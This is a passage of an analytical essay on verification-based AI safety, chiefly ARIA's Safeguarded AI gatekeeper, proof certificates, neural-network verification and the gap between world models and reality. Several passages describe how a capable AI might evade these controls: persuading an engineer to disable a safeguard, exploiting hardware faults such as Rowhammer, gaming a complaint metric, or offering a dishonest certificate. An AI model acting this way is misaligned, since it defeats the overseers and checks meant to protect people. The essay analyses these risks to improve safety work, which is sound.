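Conjecture has published a proposal, an introduction, a roadmap and some usable software tools. None of the documents describes a finished cognitive emulation, or a capability limit that Conjecture predicted and somebody then tested. Leahy and Alfour write that by late 2024 they had done "a fair amount of work" on emulation and had built network-analysis tools that weren't ready for wider release. They put off explaining what human cognition is and how to achieve it until "another day".

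Secrecy makes these claims hard to assess. Leahy promised Orpheus16 and NicholasKees a follow-up post within a couple of weeks, and another commenter later asked whether the answers were still coming. The roadmap gives examples of components and methods, as the two had requested, but it doesn't explain how to forecast what a system will be able to do. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* objects that outsiders would have to take any safety properties at face value, as they do with today's black-box models. It adds that news of a successful new architecture could lead competitors to copy it without the same caution.

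Conjecture's reason for secrecy is coherent, because a method for building human-level AI from understandable parts could help developers who care only about the human-level AI. But a criterion that only the developer can check gives everyone else little reason for confidence. Conjecture could have given outsiders more confidence without publishing its methods, for instance by letting an outside team try to make one small system exceed a stated limit.

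Work for ARIA probably didn't fill the gap. The unconfirmed 2025 grant would most likely have paid only for a proposal, and ARIA doesn't name the teams it funded at that stage. In November 2025 ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the selection that was due to follow because the programme's leadership thought it more likely than not that no team would be chosen. Its reason was that it expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without dedicated research.

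Cognitive emulation looks dormant as a public research programme, though Conjecture may be continuing the research privately. After the roadmap, Conjecture posted tutorials in December 2024 on using Tactics to make a simple text game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. In June 2026 the company's homepage, *Redefining AI Safety*, still said that Conjecture was building cognitive emulation, but reported no results. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy stopped being chief executive in 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit concerned with the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

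Some readers had worried from the start that the agenda would be useful only if Conjecture succeeded. A small company can usually contribute most through methods that others can add to their own systems, as Conjecture had done with its earlier research on interpreting language models. But cognitive emulation would replace those systems altogether. Defenders answered that nobody knew how to align AI, so it was worth having someone try an unusual idea that might well fail.

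That was a fair reason to fund the attempt, but it was unlikely to succeed. Conjecture admitted that its route to AGI was slower, and compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that took a lot of specialised human work and was much weaker than the self-taught AlphaZero. A slower method can succeed if governments hold back the faster ones, as Leahy and Alfour's roadmap assumes. Otherwise it has to produce something that faster developers will adopt, and they might have adopted a tested way of bounding even a modest system.

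## The Safeguarded AI gatekeeper and its probabilistic guarantee

Conjecture hoped to bound AI systems by understanding how they work, whereas ARIA's 2024 programme thesis set out a proposal for bounding a system that nobody understands. A powerful AI would supply a proof that the system met a specification, and a program simple enough for people to trust would check the proof. ARIA changed the programme's direction in 2025, but the thesis is still the fullest explanation of how a gatekeeper would work.

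### From a world model to a deployed controller

The gatekeeper starts from an ordinary frontier model. Developers make several copies and train each for a different job. For a power grid, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write the world model. Some assistants question the engineers, while others extract equations from scientific papers or fit models to measurements.
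2. People discuss which risks they will accept, and an AI assistant turns their answers into a specification.
3. People review every change to the world model and the specification, as programmers review changes to shared code.
4. Developers use reinforcement learning to train another copy of the model to run the grid, and may shrink it to make it easier to verify.
5. An AI searches for a proof certificate showing that this controller meets the specification. If the search turns up a situation in which the controller fails, developers can add that situation to the training and try again.
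6. A proof checker, which people have formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. Nobody may deploy the controller unless the checker accepts.

ARIA planned to keep the assistants in the first two steps at roughly human-level ability, but the controller and the proof-searching AI could be far more capable. This makes sense because no program can check whether a world model is right, so people have to be able to follow the assistants' work. The proof-searching AI doesn't need the same limit because a false proof fails the check no matter how capable the AI that produced it is.

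Even with a valid proof, ARIA wanted people to judge whether the benefits of each deployment exceeded the risks. The checker examines a mathematical description of the controller, so the proof applies to the software that runs on the grid only if that software computes exactly the same function. ARIA listed strong assurance of this as a stretch goal.

### The guarantee in symbols and words

The checker has to confirm a statement of this form:

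for every *C* in *I*, E[unsafe(*C*)] ≤ *p*

Here *C* is one set of initial conditions, such as the demand for electricity and the state of each power line when the AI takes over. *I* is the possibly infinite family of all initial conditions that people consider plausible. The system's trajectory is the course of events that follows. The quantity unsafe(*C*) is 1 if the trajectory is unsafe and 0 if it isn't, and E is its average over chance events such as equipment failures. Because unsafe(*C*) is always 0 or 1, this average is the probability that the trajectory is unsafe. The guarantee is that this probability is at most *p*, whichever plausible conditions the system starts from.

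The words "for every" make this stricter than a limit on the average. Suppose a system is perfectly safe in 999 of 1,000 possible starting conditions and has a 5% chance of disaster in the last. The average risk is 0.005%, which is within a limit of 0.01%. But the system doesn't meet the guarantee, because one starting condition carries 500 times the permitted risk.

ARIA also wanted proofs about parts of a system, showing that if one condition holds at a certain time, the probability of another condition holding later lies within a stated range. Engineers could then combine these results. If three substations each fail with probability at most 2 in 100,000, the chance that at least one fails is at most 6 in 100,000, whether or not the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli's warning about independence still applies when engineers want to claim that redundant parts will almost never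 fail together.

### A limit of 10⁻⁴ on added harm

The thesis contains a sample specification, which we can write slightly more simply as:

E over ω [for some person *v*, Harmed(*v*, AI, ω) and not Harmed(*v*, nothing, ω)] < 10⁻⁴

Each ω specifies one outcome for everything uncertain, such as the weather and which components break. For each ω, the world model gives two histories, one with the AI in control and one with the AI doing nothing. The AI has added harm if someone is harmed in the first history but not in the second. The chance of this must be below 1 in 10,000.

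An AI can't offset the harm it does to some people by helping others. Suppose engineers run the world model with a million values of ω, and somebody comes to harm in 500 runs if the AI does nothing but in only 200 if it is in control. The AI still fails if each of those 200 runs harms someone who would otherwise have been safe, because it has added harm at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. It passes if everyone harmed in those runs would have been harmed anyway.

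The specification depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If nobody else takes over the grid when the AI does nothing, there will be a blackout that harms many people. An AI that caused the same blackout could then meet the specification, even if the human operators it had replaced would have prevented it. Comparing the AI with those operators would often be better. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) would allow this comparison, because it defines harm relative to a default that people choose to fit the context. The paper presents this definition as only a starting point.

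The sample also treats a run that harms one person the same as a run that harms a million, and it doesn't limit how many systems people deploy. If 1,000 systems each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of adding harm, the chance that at least one did would be nearly 10%. ARIA offered the formula only as an illustration, so the people writing a real specification would have to address these issues.

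### A certificate worked through

Suppose an AI controls the pressure in a boiler. The pressure has levels from 0 to 10 and starts at 5. At 0 the boiler shuts down safely, and at 10 it bursts. At each step, the pressure rises one level with probability 0.1 and falls one level with probability 0.9. We want to prove that the chance of a burst is below 10⁻⁴. If bursts are the only way the boiler can hurt anyone, this proof also shows that the AI meets the sample specification, because the harm the AI adds can't exceed the total harm.

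The certificate is a danger score for each level *k*:

*V*(*k*) = 9^(*k* − 10)

The score is 1 at level 10 and becomes nine times smaller with each level below that. From level *k*, the expected score after one step is:

0.1 × 9^(*k* − 9) + 0.9 × 9^(*k* − 11) = 9^(*k* − 10) × (0.9 + 0.1) = *V*(*k*)

The small chance of a ninefold rise exactly balances the large chance of a ninefold fall, so the expected score stays constant. Over many runs, the average final score therefore equals the starting score, *V*(5) = 9⁻⁵. Every run that ends in a burst has a final score of 1, and no run has a score below 0. If more than 9⁻⁵ of the runs ended in a burst, the average would exceed 9⁻⁵. The chance of a burst is therefore at most 9⁻⁵, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly a sixth of the limit.

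The same certificate covers every starting level from 1 to 5, since the score is smaller at lower levels. It doesn't cover level 6, where the score is 9⁻⁴, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The true chance of a burst from level 6 is almost exactly the same as that score, so a better proof couldn't cover it either. The family *I* can therefore include levels 1 to 5 but not level 6.

We don't need to know the exact probability of a rise. The argument still works if the expected score falls, which happens whenever the chance of a rise is below 0.1. That chance could change unpredictably from step to step, provided it never exceeds 0.1. ARIA wanted world models to allow for this sort of uncertainty, which nobody can assign a probability to, as well as for ordinary chance. Mathematicians call a score that never rises in expectation a supermartingale, and ARIA listed certificates of this kind among those it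 hoped to use.

A tester would find the boiler harder to certify. The test would require about 30,000 runs without a burst, and the boiler has a 40% chance of bursting at least once in that many runs, even though it is well within the limit.

### Why checking is easier than finding

To check the certificate, a program calculates the expected next score from each of levels 1 to 9 and confirms that none is higher than the current score. It also confirms that no score is negative, that level 10 scores at least 1 and that level 5 scores less than 10⁻⁴. The check doesn't depend on where the formula came from. Suppose a dishonest AI proposed 10^(*k* − 10) instead, which would imply a burst risk of only 1 in 100,000. The expected score would then rise by 9% at every step, so the program would reject the certificate.

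Finding the formula takes more thought. For the boiler, a mathematician might guess that the score has the form *r*ᵏ and solve 0.1*r*² − *r* + 0.9 = 0, which gives *r* = 9 (or *r* = 1, which is useless). A power grid has thousands of interacting variables and no such equation, so an AI might have to try a vast number of candidates. Nobody needs to supervise this search, because the checker rejects bad candidates. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. People would need to understand those lines, but not the proof or the AI system.

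In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA suggested training neural networks to serve as certificates where nobody could write one by hand. Checking is then harder than it was for the boiler, which has only eleven levels. Voltages and temperatures vary continuously, so a checker can't try every value and must instead prove that the score never rises in expectation anywhere in the range. The score and the controller may both be neural networks, which makes the proof harder.

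### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues count the gatekeeper among the approaches they call guaranteed safe AI. Their formal definition has four parts. A policy determines how the AI acts, a world model describes the results of its actions, a specification gives the policy a value between 0 and 1 in that world, and a verifier calculates or estimates this value. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range. For the boiler, the world model consists of the ten levels above zero, the shutdown at zero and the two probabilities, and the value is the chance of a burst.

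The paper adds two requirements that mathematics can't settle. The specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should include every effect of the system that matters to the specification, and should overestimate these effects where it can't be exact.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

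| Component | Lowest level | Highest level | Level planned for the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | 2 to 4: from machine-learned causal models to models verified against the laws of physics |
| Specification | 0: none | 7: everything people might want, in every context | About 5: parts written by AI and audited by people |
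| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check | 9 at first, later 7 to 9 |

The change in the last row made success easier to reach by accepting a weaker guarantee. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper limit on the true risk, provided the world model is right. At level 7, it gives an estimate that would become correct if the computer ran forever, but nobody can say how wrong the estimate might be after a week. ARIA added level 7 in a revision of its original thesis because it wasn't sure that AI could find the stronger kind of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues allow level 7 estimates in their definition, but they write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

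### How large a network people can verify

Each year, researchers hold a competition to compare programs that verify neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

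The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than 1,000 times as many. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network classifies photographs, and the task is to determine whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph can change its label. Another network had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. One set of problems used image classifiers called vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. These had at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers had cut them to two or three layers because transformers are so difficult to verify.

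The problems closest to the boiler example concern control systems and require a proof that covers every state the system could be in. The neural networks in these problems had between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and between two and six inputs. Another set of problems, about power grids, used larger networks with up to 680,000 parameters. These networks predict how a grid should meet demand, and the verifier has to show that small changes in demand can't make the prediction break the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance. Such a proof is relevant to ARIA's plans, but it falls well short of showing that an AI can run a grid safely over time.

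Verification is hard because simple methods lose information. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these results to get 2*x*₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. But a verifier that tracks only the ranges will calculate −4 to 4, so it can't prove that the sum stays below 3.

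Better verifiers keep track of how the values depend on each other, and divide the problem into cases when that isn't enough. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. The competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks are this size. Good verifiers rule out most combinations in groups and solve many such problems within minutes, but the general problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect any method to be fast in every case. Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two processors, which halved the peak memory each one needed but made the calculated ranges much wider in deeper networks. A second method kept the ranges identical and reduced memory use by between 34% and 39%.

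ARIA's answer was to train controllers that are easy to verify, which may make them less capable. Ladner and colleagues report that one image classifier designed this way labeled 83.5% of ordinary images correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66% of images that the classifier would still give the right label after tiny changes. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image and ran out of time on almost 7% of them. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, but the verifier ran out of time on 14%.

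Language models are also hard to verify because people can type almost anything into them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every prompt, so verification is practical only for inputs with a compact mathematical description, such as a formal grammar. Nobody is close to proving that a general chatbot will never help with a crime. The verification required for ARIA's gatekeeper is easier, since the controller would have one job and take measurements as its inputs.

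Most of these results also lack the small trusted checker that the gatekeeper relies on. A verifier in the competition can declare a network safe without supplying a proof, so users have to trust the whole program. Ladner and colleagues found that eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed program gave 94. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs of safety that others can check.

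### Checking each action instead

ARIA described another version of the gatekeeper that doesn't require a proof about the network. A verifier checks each action just before the AI takes it, and a backup controller takes over if the action fails the check.

In the earlier water tank example, the tank holds 100 litres, up to 3 litres flow in each minute, and 5 flow out if the valve is open. An unverified AI decides when to open the valve. If the backup controller takes over, it opens the valve. Suppose the level is 96 and the AI proposes to keep the valve shut. The level will reach at most 99, and the backup can bring it down from there, so the verifier allows the action. At 98, the same action could take the level to 101, so the verifier blocks it and the backup opens the valve.

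Each permitted action leaves the tank in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, so the level never passes 100. This proof depends on the verifier and the backup, which are both simple. It would hold even if the AI had a trillion parameters and were trying to flood the building.

The verifier has to be fast. Under ARIA's scheme, the backup also takes over if the check runs out of time, so a slow verifier would leave the backup in charge most of the time. The backup may keep a grid stable but run it expensively. In a system with random events, the verifier can show only that the backup will very likely succeed, and the small remaining risks can accumulate. At one step a second, a one-in-a-billion risk per step could reach 3% over a year.

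The method also needs a backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues note that simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Some actions, such as publishing a password or releasing a virus from a laboratory, cannot be undone by any backup. The verifier would have to predict the consequences of these actions, which makes it as dependent on the world model as the original gatekeeper.

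### AI that searches for proofs

Better AI should reduce the effort of finding proofs, which has long kept formal verification out of most software. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) describe writing large proofs about critical systems as still highly manual. They trained language models on unfinished proofs paired with the next step. Conventional tools try to repair any of the model's steps that the proof assistant rejects, and they finish simple parts of the proof when the search gets stuck. The model can make mistakes without compromising the proof, because the proof assistant checks every step.

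AI can also build the verification tools. Wehbe and Bak of Stony Brook University used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to create Vibecheck, a neural-network verifier, in two months. Ladner and colleagues ranked it second in the 2026 competition, close behind α,β-CROWN, and recorded no wrong answers from it.

In November 2026 a much larger proof became a test of how far checking could scale. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second would need almost 200 days without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the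 Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A version with 76,000 lines appeared four days later, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

Proofs about AI controllers may continue to take a lot of effort, because developers need a new one each time they retrain a controller. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the effort per proof to fall sharply once people can reuse good specifications and verification methods. This seems plausible for similar controllers in similar settings. But somebody still has to write the statement to be proved for each power grid, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof even if that statement is the wrong one to prove.

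## Whether a proof about a model holds in the world

An AI system with a valid proof certificate can still be dangerous. The main objection to counting such a certificate as success has three premises:

1. A proof shows what happens in a world model, not in the world.
2. The world model may contain errors or leave things out.
3. A capable system may cause harm through whatever the model leaves out.

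Proponents of guaranteed safe AI accept that a proof applies only to a model. They disagree with critics about whether people can make good enough models and how easily an AI system could exploit the remaining faults. Even with a perfect model, the specification might permit something harmful.

### A valid proof with a wrong number

In the boiler example, the pressure starts at level 5 and ends at either 0 (a safe shutdown) or 10 (a burst). The certificate proves that if the pressure rises with probability 0.1 at each step, the chance of a burst is at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁴.

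Suppose engineers measured that probability when the boiler was new, and scale has since built up in its pipes, so that the true chance of a rise is 0.2. A fall is now four times as likely as a rise, and the chance of a burst is:

(4⁵ − 1)/(4¹⁰ − 1) = 1/(4⁵ + 1) = 1/1,025 ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁴

This is nearly ten times the limit, yet the proof is still correct for a boiler whose pressure rises with probability 0.1. The checker would accept it again. Doubling that probability has such a large effect because a burst requires five more rises than falls. Each of those five rises makes a burst nine times less likely in the model but only four times less likely in reality, so over all five the difference is a factor of (9/4)⁵, or about 58.

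Engineers can allow for this if they know that the number is uncertain. If they assume only that the chance of a rise is at most 0.2, the score 4^(*k* − 10) works as a certificate for every boiler that fits this assumption. At level 5 it gives 4⁻⁵, which is too high, but at level 3 it gives 4⁻⁷, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The engineers can restore the guarantee by starting the boiler at level 3 or below, though they give up some pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of deliberate overestimate.

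Problems that nobody has thought of are much harder to allow for. If the engineers give a 99% probability to the original model and 1% to the boiler with scale in its pipes, the overall risk is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is still acceptable. But if they reserve the 1% for unknown problems, they can't calculate the risk of a burst in those cases. It could be as high as 100%, so the best overall limit they can prove is about 1%, which is a hundred times too high. To support a limit of 10⁻⁴ in this way, they would have to be more than 99.99% confident that the model omits nothing important.

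According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps. For a controller that acts once a second, an ε of one in a million guarantees only about a 92% chance of meeting the specification for a whole day. Keeping the day's risk of failure below 10⁻⁴ requires an ε of about one in a billion. By the 3/*n* rule, establishing this by observation alone would require engineers to compare the model with reality every second for about 80 years without finding a discrepancy. This bound is pessimistic, since many errors in a model are harmless, but engineers with a proof still need evidence about rare events.

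### Whether people can build good enough models

Critics point out that nobody has such proofs for comparable systems today. Makers of self-driving cars use formal methods on simplified models of the road, but none has proved that its cars won't crash. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim substantially too much for it.

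The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI is now reducing the labour that deterred people from attempting proofs. But progress in finding proofs may not bring equal progress in modelling, because an AI searching for proofs can have each attempt checked immediately, and there is no equivalent check for a model of the human body.

Biology is a hard case because proving that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require a model of what it does inside human bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Those facts are hard to collect. When researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

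However, a model needs only as much detail as its specification requires. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a fairly easy early project, building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, so its designers wouldn't have to model a human body. The proof wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

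Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be able to predict their results, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is a good answer to the claim that the world is too chaotic to model. But a guarantee has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker needs to understand only one that works. The AI's own model might also be a mass of numbers that nobody could audit.

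Their most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. For example, testing relies on the trials resembling actual use, and Scientist AI relies on its Predictor coming close to the posterior. Making assumptions explicit is an advantage because people can inspect and challenge them, but the assumptions may still be too unreliable to support a limit such as 10⁻⁴.

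People also need to know that the proof describes the system they are using. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see what is running on the company's computers, so a published certificate might belong to a different model. ARIA treats this as an open problem in its 2026 thesis and suggests that existing work on supply-chain security and confidential computing could help.

### How an AI system could exploit a gap

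Training a controller in a model could make the model's errors more harmful, because training rewards whatever works in the model. Suppose a model of a power grid assumes that transformers last 40 years however heavily operators load them. Overloading them does no harm in the model, so training will favour controllers that do it. This can happen even if the controller has no bad intentions and doesn't know about the error. A longer search for the best controller is more likely to find one that exploits the error.

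A more capable system might exploit a gap deliberately. If it can write to the engineers, and the model leaves out how they respond, it might persuade one of them to switch off a safeguard. It might also exploit the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the machines that ran them. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory works correctly doesn't rule this out.

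How much this matters depends on what the system can do. A controller that only opens and closes a valve affects the world through the water, which engineers can study thoroughly, but a system that writes text can affect the world through anyone who reads it.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people by listing everything they might do, without assigning probabilities, and then to prove that the specification holds in every case. This could work for a boiler operator with three buttons, since a proof can cover every order in which the operator might press them. It works badly for persuasion, because if the list includes people doing whatever a message suggests, almost any useful message could lead to harm, and a strict verifier would have to block most useful messages.

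### Monitoring, audit and choice of domain

ARIA wants software to check, while a system is running, whether new observations fit the world model. For the scaled-up boiler, the world model would predict about 20 rises in 200 steps, but a monitor would record about 40. Those steps would cover about 24 runs of the boiler, with a 2% chance of a burst during them, so the monitor would probably reveal the model's error before a burst happened.

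A sudden change is harder to detect. About a third of the bursts at the higher probability come from five rises in a row, so the monitor would get only five observations before the explosion. Monitors also miss anything their designers don't measure, such as an engineer who has changed sides.

Detecting an error helps only if a backup can respond safely, and a backup that relies on the same wrong model may fail too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose backup system has fewer safety requirements and a model with weaker assumptions. The car might not be able to finish its journey, but it could still pull over in conditions the main model didn't cover.

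The 2024 ARIA thesis required human audit, which is supposed to find gaps before a system runs. The 2026 thesis predicts that trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so it calls for tools that show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions. Auditors can correct a doubtful number fairly easily, but they can notice a missing mechanism only if they think of it.

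The most convincing reply is to use the method only in domains that people already understand. ARIA's 2024 criteria favoured applications where scientists broadly agree on how things work, engineers can measure what matters, and small differences in starting conditions don't make the predictions useless. Power grids are complicated but fit these criteria fairly well. Some other areas that ARIA was exploring, such as epidemics and long-term research planning, fit them less well because they depend so much on how people behave. This restriction makes the method's guarantees more credible, but much of the objection still applies to general-purpose AI.

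### Who decides what counts as harm

A power grid is fairly easy to specify because its most important quantities are physical. A specification can require the frequency to stay within 1% of 50 hertz and every line to stay below a certain temperature, and instruments can measure both. But somebody still has to decide which districts lose power first in a shortage and how much extra risk of a blackout people should accept for cheaper electricity.

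In its 2024 plan, ARIA left these choices to diverse groups of stakeholders. It warned that a method for making AI meet arbitrary specifications would be risky if the specifications ignored some of the people they affected. In 2026 ARIA was still looking for legitimate ways to combine conflicting preferences.

"Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Advice to leave a job, for instance, may help one person and harm another. A specification could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably extract beliefs from a black-box model. People also disagree about what harm is. Persuasion raises all these problems. For example, the same message might convince one patient to take a useful medicine and another to take one that is dangerous for them.

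Developers could substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints. But a capable system might reduce complaints by discouraging people from complaining. Dalrymple and colleagues call this an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

People can sometimes specify what a whole system must do even if they can't specify its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian that would let a verifier check a car's vision software, but engineers can still specify that the car mustn't hit anything. The same approach could set limits on parts of a general assistant's work. "Spend no more than £100 and email only the people on this list" is a precise requirement, though it doesn't cover what the emails persuade those people to do.

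Specifications can go wrong even for tiny programs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. In a second example, expert reviewers had rated a specification for finding the common elements of two lists as "strong". It required every element in the answer to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but it didn't require the answer to include every common element, so a program that always returned an empty list would meet it. An automated test found this omission after the experts had missed it. Any plan that relies on human audit could miss similar errors.

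AI can help people say what they mean. TiCoder, a tool Lahiri helped develop, finds inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which answer is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested a similar approach for safety, in which AI generates cases where two proposed specifications differ.

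This method requires people to recognise the right answer. A programmer knows whether a list should contain the number 2 once or twice, but may not know whether career advice will look harmful in ten years. Lahiri stresses that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. But a power grid has millions of users who want different things. Most of the results so far also concern small, self-contained programs.

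Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal objective. This is a fair point against anyone who expects reinforcement learning to avoid the problem, since a reward can be as badly chosen as a specification. But it is no reason to think anyone can write an adequate specification for general assistance.

### What seL4's proofs leave out

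The best evidence about proofs in practice comes from ordinary software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and a proof of about 480,000 lines. The code took two person-years to design and write, and the proof took another 11. The proof shows that the code always behaves as its formal specification describes. Further proofs show that, in a suitable configuration, programs can't change or read each other's data without permission.

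seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what these results depend on. People have to trust about 340 lines of low-level code in the version for ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware has to work as the model predicts, and devices that write directly to memory mustn't overwrite the kernel. For one part of the proof, about how the kernel accesses memory, readers have to trust that the developers identified every necessary condition.

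The proof of confidentiality assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers acknowledge that this is false, because the model leaves out timing. A program might learn a secret by measuring how long the computer takes to do something. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of attack that used timing to read secrets from common processors. The kernel's proof is still valid, but it applies only to leaks through the channels in the model.

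This is the world-model gap in a system far simpler than a power grid. Engineers can still use the list of assumptions to find a few places that need other kinds of checking. The seL4 developers add that users may expect behaviour that nobody has proved, so the kernel also has a specification gap.

Verified software can still have faults where its proof's assumptions are wrong. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in C compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor. The compilers included CompCert, which is verified. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware, both of which its proof had assumed to be correct. Every other compiler tested had errors in its middle stages, but six processor-years of testing found no such errors in CompCert, whose middle stages were verified.

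### The attacks on HACMS vehicles

Premise 3 concerns an intelligent adversary that looks for gaps, which random tests don't imitate. A programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), run by the US defence research agency DARPA, provides better evidence. It hired professional hackers to attack a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, among other vehicles. The hackers had the source code and six weeks for each of the first three rounds in this table:

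| Stage | What the attackers could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | Full documentation and code | They took control of the quadcopter in flight and found serious flaws in every vehicle |
| Phase 1 | The same, against a quadcopter with rebuilt software | They couldn't break in |
| Phase 2 | Also full control of an unverified Linux system on board, which seL4 kept separate | They destroyed the camera software but couldn't disrupt the flight |
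| Phase 3 | Malicious software from a maintenance worker or inside a camera | They couldn't make the helicopter leave its permitted area |

In 2013 the hackers were able to crash the original version of the helicopter or send it anywhere they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers. In February 2017 a later version withstood such attacks in flight with a safety pilot on board.

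These results count against the idea that a clever adversary will always find a way around a proof. The hackers knew the design and, in Phase 2, already controlled software inside the vehicle. But six weeks without a break-in is still only a test result. The rules, which a capable AI system wouldn't have to follow, also kept the hackers from challenging some of the most important assumptions. They couldn't touch the vehicles during the remote attacks, the programme assumed that the hardware was correct, and radio jamming was out of scope.

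The proofs also covered much less than flight safety. They showed, for example, that the quadcopter ignored any message without valid credentials. The developers acknowledge that their tools didn't yet provide an overall proof of security, and that the approach works when a system's architecture can enforce the desired property by itself. HACMS therefore gives good support to proofs about which parts of a computer a program can reach, but much less to proofs about what an AI controller's permitted actions will do to people, the kind ARIA's original gatekeeper needed.

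## What the Safeguarded AI programme now counts as success

In 2026 ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI to computer security, where HACMS had already shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. Outsiders will find much of the new work easier to check than the original plan. But ARIA no longer explains when it would be safe to use AI far more capable than people.

### The three targets of 2024

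The 2024 thesis set a target for each part of the programme. ARIA chose each one to answer a particular objection:

| Part | Objection | Target | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A working toolkit that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write world models and specifications, with a proof checker for AI systems to use | Kept and enlarged |
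| Machine learning | Provably safe AI wouldn't be economically competitive | A learned controller for an important complex system, tested in simulation, with verified limits on the probability of harm and better performance and resilience than uncertified controllers | Cancelled |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation that keeps one in production use in a valuable domain | Replaced by cybersecurity projects |

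The machine-learning target was the easiest of these to test. For a power grid, researchers could have given a certified controller and an ordinary one the same simulated year of demand and equipment failures. The certified controller would have had to run the grid more cheaply, cope better with the failures and have a valid certificate. The applications teams were to write the benchmarks, so the developers wouldn't have judged their own work. The thesis left the permitted probability of harm and the margin of improvement to be set for each application.

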